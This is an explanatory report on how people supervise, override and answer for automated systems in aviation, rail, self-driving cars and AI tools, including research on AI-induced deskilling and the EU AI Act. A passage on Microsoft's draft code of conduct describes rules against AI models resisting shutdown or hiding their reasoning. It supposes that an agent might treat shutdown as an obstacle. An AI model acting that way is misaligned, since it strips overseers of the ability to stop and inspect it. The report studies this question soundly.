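In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error as a factor. Pilots also made such errors before autopilots were common, so this doesn't show that automation had eroded their skills. Almost every group the panel interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on hand-flying ability. The panel still recommended that pilots get regular opportunities to practise hand-flying, on ordinary flights and in training.

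The FAA's non-binding 2022 guidance says that an airline's manual flying policy should encourage pilots to fly by hand, including a whole departure or arrival from time to time, and to practise with different combinations of systems switched off. The captain decides when, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the state of the aircraft. The guidance advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

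The evidence doesn't yet support any particular quota. Ebbatson's pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the past month, and the results show a trend but no point at which practice becomes sufficient. Leaving the choice to captains also has a drawback, because pilots who lack confidence in their own flying probably need practice most and are the least likely to seek it. The working group heard that some pilots lacked this confidence and were more comfortable letting the automation fly.

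Pilots who practise with passengers on board also expose them to the errors that practice is meant to prevent. Some pilots told Ebbatson this was a "catch 22", because flying by hand adds to their workload and makes it easier to stray outside limits, but leaving the autopilot on lets their skills decay. Ebbatson's thesis opens with an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach by hand in fairly good weather at East Midlands airport in England. They forgot to select a mode, ended up slightly high, then let the speed fall too far and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual skill inadequate.

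A simulator removes that danger, but simulator time is scarce. Ebbatson could test pilots only when their airline's simulator had a spare half hour after a licence check. The exercises also become predictable. Trainers told the working group that pilots know the standard hand-flown exercises so well that their performance may not reveal their underlying skill. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the three faults no better than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

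The FAA therefore recommends that training include surprises and scenarios that continue to a landing. For example, if the control that trims the aircraft's nose up or down keeps moving when it shouldn't, the crew should have to stop it, work out what happened, talk to air traffic control and land the damaged aircraft by hand. Ending the exercise once the aircraft is stable would test little beyond the first few memorised actions.

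Long-haul crews need extra attention under any such policy. They include additional pilots so that some can rest, but the whole crew shares only one take-off and one landing per flight.

### Alternating manual and automatic driving on GoA2 lines

A GoA2 railway can schedule practice more easily than an airline. The driver is already in the cab, and automatic train protection stays on during manual driving, so a poor stop may overshoot the platform but shouldn't cause a collision.

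The main drawback of manual practice is that it reduces the line's capacity. Suppose a train driven by hand loses four seconds at each of 25 stops, or 100 seconds over the whole line. If trains run every two minutes, it will delay the train behind it long before the terminus, but if they run every ten minutes, hardly anyone will notice. This favours giving each driver some manual trips in the evening or at weekends and using ATO in the rush hour.

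Drivers are most likely to need manual control when something is wrong, such as when rails are slippery or a fault has disrupted a busy service. Off-peak practice on dry rails maintains only the easiest part of the job. Simulators can provide some practice in the harder conditions.

Washington's Metro stopped using ATO after a collision in June 2009 that killed nine people, and its operators drove by hand for over 15 years. ATO returned on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the other lines in 2025. The operators who began monitoring it had been driving manually every working day, so their skills were still fresh. Operators hired since then have far less experience of manual driving, so the railway has to arrange the practice that their longer-serving colleagues got from ordinary work.

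### New skills that automation adds

People who work with automation also have to learn things that manual operators never needed. They must understand its modes, know its operating limits, and recognise the signs of particular failures, including failures of its sensors.

Modes cause the most trouble on flight decks. The working group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Some airlines make pilots call out every mode change, but observers on normal flights found that crews who did so correctly could still become confused. The crews who avoided confusion worked out in advance what the aircraft would do.

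Knowing the automation's limits is just as important. An autopilot in vertical speed mode holds a chosen rate of climb even when the engines can't sustain it and the aircraft slows down. In 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet used this mode to climb to 41,000 feet, where the aircraft had dangerously little speed in reserve, and it crashed. But people can only learn the limits they are told about, and Ford's manual left out the one that mattered in the BlueCruise crashes.

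Failure signatures are harder to teach because there are too many of them. The FAA accepts that no airline can train pilots for every malfunction, so it recommends general habits, such as checking whether a number is roughly reasonable before trusting it. This check matters for typing errors as well as for faults. Pilots failed to notice 44% of the data-entry and usage errors in a sample cited in the guidance.

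Training these skills takes time that could have gone to flying by hand. The skills also depend on some of the same knowledge, since a pilot who can't estimate the right descent speed can't tell when the computer's figure is absurd.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss among people who work with AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyze the same video and mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without the tool after they had become used to it.

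The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. In the second period, the examination date determined whether doctors had AI, so they could not save it for difficult patients. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the first period and 22.4% in the second, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education company. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

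If the patients in the two periods were similar, doctors in the second period missed about a fifth of the people whose adenomas they would have found in the first. The comparison covers 795 examinations from the first period and 648 from the second. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed between the periods, such as a heavier workload, could have caused the drop. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but other differences could still explain it. The variation between centres suggests that local circumstances mattered.

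The doctors also probably didn't lose a skill in the ordinary sense. Experienced specialists who were still doing colonoscopies are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen and searched less thoroughly without it. Budzyń and colleagues describe a negative effect on doctors' behaviour. As in vigilance research, the detection rate alone can't show whether they saw less or just reported less. Reminders or regular AI-free days might quickly fix a habit of searching less, but lost perceptual skill would need retraining.

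### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on people who did not yet have the skill being tested. The skill was using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The 52 participants knew Python, and most had at least four years of programming experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full correct solution on request.

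Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors in it. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill most useful for checking an AI's code. The AI group finished the coding task in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, too small a difference to rule out chance.

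Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 24 min | 68% |
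| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the work scored about as well as those without it, or better. But the 26 AI users were spread over six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. Participants also chose their own patterns, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The table suggests how to use AI while learning, but only a further experiment could show that telling people to work this way would help them.

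The main result is much firmer because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. It is still imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from quite small to very large. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later or whether the AI users would catch up with more experience. Participants were also told to work fast and had no particular reason to learn Trio. Someone who expects to maintain the code for a year at work might take more care. However, The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* notes that agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, could make the effect worse.

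### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The colonoscopists could already do the job before the AI arrived, while the programmers were new to Trio. People often call both losing a skill and never acquiring it deskilling, but the two problems need different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill can usually regain it with a refresher course or regular practice, while someone who never acquired it has to learn it from the start.

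The reassuring results about pilots depend on this distinction, because hand control resists forgetting only if the pilot first learned it thoroughly. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on basic flying. All 16 of their pilots had trained extensively without an autopilot or flight director, and some of the pilots Ebbatson studied had spent years on older airliners with little automation. Fewer new pilots will have either kind of experience. In 2013 the FAA working group heard concerns that pilots without much hand-flying experience might never get the chance to build it.

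Failing to acquire a skill is also harder to detect than losing one. An employer can notice that an experienced worker has got worse, but a new worker who has always used AI has no earlier record to compare with, and their output may look fine. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) makes this point about competitive programmers, who can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing greatly in what they have learned.

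Yao looked for signs of AI use in programmers' online practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, a university contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already filtered out those who used AI as a substitute for practice, so the result doesn't mean that AI generally made people better programmers.

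Tests without AI are useful, but they need a fair comparison. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The paper does not attribute the gap to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

An employer that wants competent overseers in ten years may have to pay new staff to do some work by hand that a machine could do faster. This is easier to justify for some skills than others. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because anyone can look up syntax, and focused on the understanding needed to tell whether code is right. By the same reasoning, a future pilot may not need to navigate by radio beacon, but will still need to notice when the aircraft isn't where the computer shows it.

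## Who may override whom, and who is held responsible

A pilot who notices that the computer is showing the wrong position for the aircraft still needs the authority and the means to act. On some machines the computer can override the person, while on others the person has final authority but may learn of the problem too late to use it, and still be blamed.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

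Flemisch and colleagues (2012), working on highly automated cars for a European research project, proposed a way to check whether a division of work makes sense, based on four terms. Ability is having what it takes to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, including enough time and the right tools. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, including steering, braking and changing who does either. Control is actual influence over events, so someone can have ability and authority without exercising control. Responsibility is both a duty assigned in advance and the accountability or blame that follows.

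For any task, the framework requires that

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be held responsible for more than they were allowed to control, or be allowed to control more than they can handle. The most extreme violation is when a machine does the whole job but a person is still held fully responsible.

The inequality is useful as a pair of questions about each task. Did the person have permission to do what they are held responsible for, and could they have done it in the time available? The inequality can't be calculated, because responsibility has no unit.

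The project deliberately broke the rule in its own car. The car braked by itself in emergencies too sudden for a driver to handle, but the driver could still override it because the law at the time required this.

Flemisch and colleagues also describe two ways control can go wrong. If the driver thinks the car is steering when the system has switched off, nobody is steering. The drivers who accidentally turned off Tesla's automatic steering had this problem. If the driver and the car both steer, they may work against each other.

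### A train that overrules its driver

Automatic train protection is the simplest case of a machine overruling a person. Once it has applied the brakes, the driver can't release them until the system allows it.

The driver has lost authority only over speed, which ATP handles more reliably. Brandenburger's paper on staff roles, published by the European Union Agency for Railways, recommends that whoever performs an action also be responsible for it wherever possible, and ATP comes fairly close to this. The driver is still responsible for obstacles, which ATP doesn't detect. The paper lists places without full ATP protection among the situations where automated railways will still need people. In those places, the driver regains authority over speed and responsibility for it.

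Disagreements between the driver and ATP are also fairly harmless. Either can brake when the other would not, and neither can cancel the other's braking. The train therefore slows or stops when they disagree, and a stopped train is usually safe.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. Designers of other machines often start from the principle that the human must always have it. In a made-up example, three out of 30 alarms are real, and the person would deal with two of those three. A machine that acts on every alarm prevents one accident that the person would not, and intervenes needlessly 27 times. Giving the machine final authority is worthwhile if an accident is more than 27 times as bad as a needless intervention.

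ATP passes this test easily because a needless stop delays a train by only a few minutes. A system that pushes an aircraft's nose down near the ground may not pass, because doing so without good reason can cause an accident.

### Airbus and Boeing flight limits

Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle to the airflow. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, these limits are normally hard, so however far the pilot moves the stick, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load the wings beyond about 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, or let it stall.

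Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can get the aircraft's maximum performance without having to judge where its limits are. When a US Airways Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain pulled the stick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall. Everyone on board survived, but according to the NTSB, the software enforcing the limits also weakened the aircraft's response to his last attempt to raise the nose.

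The argument for soft limits is that engineers can't foresee every emergency, and a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely. A hard limit might have made that recovery impossible, though it might also have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

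Hard limits also depend on the sensors. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its data units began sending false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pitched it sharply down. More than 100 people were injured, many from hitting the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for a moment.

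In the framework's terms, an Airbus captain answers for the whole flight without full authority over it. This is reasonable as long as the computers are better than a person at finding the aircraft's limits. On the Qantas flight, the computers had more authority than ability because they could no longer determine how the aircraft was flying. Airbus's designers partly allow for this by removing protections when the computers detect unreliable data. This happened on Air France 447 and left the pilots with more authority than they had practised using.

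The accident record does not clearly show that either company's approach is safer, because their aircraft differ in too many other ways and accidents in which this choice decided the outcome are rare.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing has traditionally given pilots final authority, which makes the history of the 737 MAX more surprising. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor showed too steep an angle to the airflow, it tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

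Late in development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The system took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. A pilot could counter it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this interruption for MCAS because the system could not have worked otherwise.

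The flight crew manual did not explain any of this. Boeing reasoned that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, because a fault in it would look like runaway trim, a failure they had already learned to stop by flipping two switches.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

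Some evidence supports Boeing's reasoning. The night before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted nose-down movement without simulating these other alarms. Boeing had therefore overestimated how quickly an ordinary crew would recognise the problem.

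After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the fault and the switches. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew flipped the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail back with the manual wheel. They then restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Lion Air pilots were fully responsible for the flight and formally had the authority to switch MCAS off. Boeing had made them less able to do so by not giving them the information that would have explained what they were seeing. Knowledge alone was not enough for the Ethiopian crew, who also needed time and a lower speed.

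In the redesigned version, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Legal responsibility was settled less clearly. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA, but the government later found that Boeing had broken the agreement. The case never went to trial, and a judge dismissed it at the government's request in November 2025. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

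### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had clear authority to intervene.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

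With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision by braking within its permitted limits. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. But the system didn't alert her until the delay was over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to keep it from interfering.

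Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, roughly one second before the impact. A television show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she had been listening to the show and checking work messages on another device.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers inadequately, and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

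In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Outcomes like this led the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish to coin the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the driver, except that here the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. In an *Observer* column, posted on Memex as *Moral crumple zones*, John Naughton applies the idea to Uber's safety driver, the Air France pilots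 and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Elish criticised the comforting phrase "human in the loop" in a conference abstract that appears in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. The phrase implies that human judgement can always override the machine. In practice, several people and systems share control, which makes it much harder to say who is accountable.

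Vigilance research supports part of this argument. An employer that asks someone to watch a mostly reliable car alone for hours should expect lapses. The job itself largely causes them, and punishing whoever is on duty won't prevent the next one.

But a supervisor can also be at fault for not paying attention. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, watching the road was her job, and Uber's rules banned phones. She also chose to put on a television show, unlike someone who daydreams, which is mostly involuntary. The Lion Air pilots fit Elish's term much better, because they were fighting a system that nobody had described to them.

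It seems fairest to judge supervisors on the choices within their power, such as putting the phone away or reporting that they are too tired, and not on whether they catch every failure. By that standard, Uber still has a great deal to answer for, because it had the ability and authority to keep a second person in the car, check the camera recordings and warn the driver earlier. The driver's conviction doesn't show that the company deserved less blame, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If there was an injustice in Tempe, it was that only the driver faced a criminal charge.

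### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before self-driving cars arrive. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is someone sitting where they could take control of an authorised car while its self-driving feature is on. That person generally commits no offence arising from how the car is driven.

Each authorised car must instead have a company or other body that answers for its driving, called the authorised self-driving entity, as SHMA's *Automated vehicles act 2024 one year on* explains. Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, only cars that can travel "safely and legally" by themselves in the intended places and conditions can be authorised. A level 2 car can't meet that test, so its driver gets no protection.

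The immunity has limits.

| Situation | Position of the person in the seat |
|---|---|
| The car speeds or drives dangerously by itself | Immune |
| The person is drunk or has no licence | Liable as any driver would be |
| The person takes over, and an offence results from what the car did just before | Immune, if their own driving was careful and competent |
| The time allowed for a takeover runs out | Immunity normally ends |
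| The person gets out and leaves the car illegally parked | Liable |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | Liable |
| The person has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't | No immunity |

The person can therefore stop watching the road, but must stay fit to drive and ready to take over when asked. This mostly satisfies the framework, because responsibility for the driving moves to the organisation that controls the software.

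When the takeover period ends, a person who is still working out what is happening loses the immunity. The evidence on takeover times suggests that a few people will be in this position. The Act limits their liability in two ways. It does not treat the car's own behaviour as theirs, so a prosecutor would still have to show what they did or failed to do. They can also keep the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

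A defendant who claims the immunity must normally prove that the feature was on and that the takeover period had not expired. They will probably need data from the car to do this, and the company behind the car has its own interest in what the data show.

The Act doesn't set the length of the takeover period, which depends on the requirements for each authorisation. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the legislation as light on detail and notes that dividing liability clearly will require several sets of regulations. The government has said it aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested the immunity.

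### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with overseers of a much wider range of systems. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that sort job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure.

Article 14 is mostly about ability. The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the system, overseers must be able to

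- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

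Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

The Act originally applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

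Together, the articles require overseers to have both ability and authority, which they lacked in most of the transport cases. The articles place the duties on organisations, so the individual overseer is not the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. But the Act doesn't specify how much training is enough, how many decisions one person can reasonably review in an hour, or how to test whether the oversight catches any errors. An employer could give someone a short course, a stop button and 500 cases a day, and argue that it had complied. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps.

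The Act also doesn't settle whether an employee who approves a bad decision is personally liable; other laws govern that. Many AI agents fall outside these articles. For example, an agent that writes ordinary business software is usually not a high-risk system.

### Aviation's AI levels

The AI Act's oversight articles don't apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, because the EU regulates those products under separate laws. For aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning grades an application partly by how much authority the user keeps.

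| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

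At level 2A the system helps with the user's goal, and the designers decide in advance how the tasks are divided. At 2B the person and the system share a goal and can redistribute the work as they go. The person at 2B is much like a monitor, and the person at 3A is much like a fallback.

Grading by authority improves on scales that describe only the machine, because designers must state who can overrule whom. Boeing would have found this awkward to state for MCAS, although MCAS used no machine learning and would not have needed a level.

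A grade still shows only what the user is allowed to do. A pilot with "full" authority over a system has little real control if the system gives advice faster than anyone can check it, as Bainbridge argued about process computers. EASA's paper says designers should make a system's output understandable to its users, but its detailed guidance stops at level 2 and leaves level 3, where users have the least authority, for later work. The levels also don't determine who is liable after an accident.

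### Microsoft's draft rules on shutdown

Laws and aviation guidance govern what people build and how they supervise it. An AI company can also try to train a model to accept human authority. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) for public consultation. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

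The ban on resisting shutdown protects the authority of the people in charge, and the ban on hidden reasoning protects their ability to judge what a model is doing. Neither rule has an exact equivalent in transport. A train's brake works without a rule against resisting it, but an AI agent pursuing a goal might treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is too early to say how reliably a model would follow it.

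The code also covers less than a customer might assume. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it applies to Microsoft's own models but not to other companies' models hosted by Microsoft. A business that runs one of those models through Microsoft's cloud can't rely on the code when deciding how closely to supervise the agent.

Even for Microsoft's own models, a rule about accepting shutdown can't determine who in the customer's organisation may order one, or ensure that this person notices the need in time. The customer has to name someone, give them working access to the controls, and make sure they won't get into trouble for stopping an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

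## The work left for people when there is no driver

At GoA3, GoA4 and SAE level 4, nobody sits at the controls in normal service. The driver's duties pass to software, an attendant, control room staff, or sometimes whoever is nearby. Engineers can plan most of this transfer from the driver's job description, but it leaves out some of the useful things drivers do.

### Tasks that nobody had listed

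Karvonen and colleagues' *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of what drivers contributed on the Helsinki metro, which was then planning to run its trains without drivers from 2014. Officially, the drivers moved the train and worked the doors, but they also anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around the train, and connected other people in the system with one another. A driver might slow down because a crowd on the platform looks unsteady, or tell the control room what a passenger has just said.

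The researchers concluded that a fully automated metro could become less safe and give worse service if nobody took over these roles. Helsinki never tested this prediction, because the city cancelled the automation contract in 2015. Metros elsewhere have run without staff on board since the 1980s, so the hidden tasks can't be essential everywhere. But many of those lines have fenced tracks and platform doors, which prevent many of the problems a driver would otherwise handle.

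Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues describe a simulation in which Dutch railway staff gave more concrete examples. It appears in the *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, as does the Swedish study of drivers' tasks. Drivers sometimes phone a traffic controller because they think they can make up a delay or want to know more about a problem ahead. Staff expected fewer of these calls under ATO. Controllers also described timetable errors, such as a train planned to run at 100 km/h with carriages limited to 80. They currently correct such errors as they find them, and wondered how ATO would handle them.

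In *Challenges of replacing train drivers in driverless and unattended railway mainline systems*, Jansson, Olsson and Fröidh (2023) used Swedish delay logs to study the driver's role on main lines. They object that people often treat driverless and unattended operation as one category. The difference matters when a door jams, for example, because an attendant may free it in a minute, while an unattended (GoA4) train could be stranded until a technician arrives.

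Logs record problems that occurred, including ones no designer would have imagined. But they may omit problems that a driver fixes before the train runs late, so researchers also need to watch drivers at work.

In its guidance on unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road asks designers to consider what a driver's presence achieves indirectly, such as noticing track defects or severe weather. Whatever replaces the driver must do at least as well. This standard is sensible but hard to check, because a railway may have no record of how often its drivers notice such things.

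### Who takes over the listed tasks

The table shows who or what takes over some of the driver's main duties. The GoA4 column follows the British guidance. The taxi column covers Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several US cities, and follows the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey and its other statements.

| Driver's task | GoA3 train | GoA4 train | Driverless taxi |
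|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to go on after an unexpected stop | Attendant or control room | Usually an authorised person | The car, sometimes after asking a remote assistant |
| Helping a passenger in trouble | Attendant | Controller, by voice link and camera | Support staff, by screen or app |
| Getting people out | Attendant | Railway staff, following a prepared plan | Passengers themselves, with instructions |
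| Moving a failed vehicle | Attendant, if trained to drive | Someone who boards it, a remote driver or a recovery train | Retrieval crew, occasionally police or firefighters |
| Dealing with a collision | Attendant and control room | Control room | Specialist remote team and emergency services |

A railway with unattended trains still needs staff. Under the British guidance, if a line has had no unattended service for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers must run the whole line to check that it is clear before service resumes. If a train's doors keep failing to close, they stay open until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and reset them. At a terminus, the railway must check thoroughly that nobody is still aboard before the train leaves for the depot.

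Evacuation is the hardest duty to transfer. For every part of the line, the guidance requires a plan, with timings, that is at least as effective as having staff on the train. On a long viaduct or in a tunnel, an operator may struggle to meet this standard without stationing staff nearby.

### Attendants on the Docklands Light Railway

On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant called a passenger service agent checks the platform at each stop and closes the doors from a panel beside one of the doorways. The train then drives itself to the next station while the agent checks tickets and answers questions.

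When something fails, the agent can deal with a faulty door, calm passengers and lead them off the train once the control room has made the track safe. If the automatic driving stops working, the agent can unlock a console at the front and drive. Driving goes beyond the basic GoA3 role, but it means a fault doesn't have to leave the train stranded.

These attendants need a wide range of skills, including some they rarely use, such as emergency driving, but they don't have to watch the track for hours. The train has usually stopped before they have to drive it, so they have time to prepare, but someone who seldom drives will still need scheduled practice. A manually driven train also behaves differently from the automatic ones around it. In April 1991 two Docklands trains collided near West India Quay, one running automatically and the other under manual control.

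The attendant could also work with an expert in a control room. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe a German project that is considering this for regional trains, where a remote operator would help the attendant resolve disruptions. Someone would be on board to look behind a panel or speak to a frightened passenger, and the railway would not have to train every attendant to diagnose every fault.

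Passengers seem to value having someone aboard. In a European survey of 519 people that Lo and colleagues report, support was strong for GoA3 but much weaker for GoA4, partly because respondents worried about safety and the absence of staff. The survey is evidence of what people will accept, but it doesn't show that an attendant makes them safer.

### The Yokohama train that set off backwards

On 1 June 2019, an unattended train on the Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus. It moved off in the wrong direction, travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffers at roughly 25 km/h, injuring more than a dozen passengers.

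The Japan Transport Safety Board found that a wire carrying the direction command to the motors had broken. Without a new command, the motor controls kept the direction of the previous trip, so when the automatic system started the train, it reversed into the buffers.

If the train accelerated steadily, it took about seven seconds to reach the buffers. A driver in the leading cab would have felt it move the wrong way and might well have braked in time. An attendant halfway down the train might also have stopped it, but less reliably. Staff in a control room had very little chance, because the train did not detect a problem and so sent no alert.

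The company could prevent a repeat by changing the circuits, which is a better safeguard against a broken wire than a person who might be looking elsewhere. A person on board is mostly useful when something fails in a way the engineers have not thought of. The Seaside Line was able to resume within days with drivers at the controls only because it still had people who knew how to drive the trains. It did not return to automatic running until the end of August.

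### The steps of a remote intervention

Remote work normally begins with a request from the machine. At Waymo, software passes each request to an available assistant certified for that type of problem. Tasks range in complexity from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The company says its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed without help, and that they resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers. But remote help depends on the machine detecting that it has a problem, and the Yokohama train did not detect its problem.

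The remote assistant then has to understand the scene without a driver's knowledge of the past few minutes, and may be seeing the street for the first time. In the German prototype for trains, a large wall display adds to the camera view by showing the operator, dispatcher and traffic controllers the same picture of the whole area. This helps, but an operator watching video can't smell smoke or feel an odd vibration.

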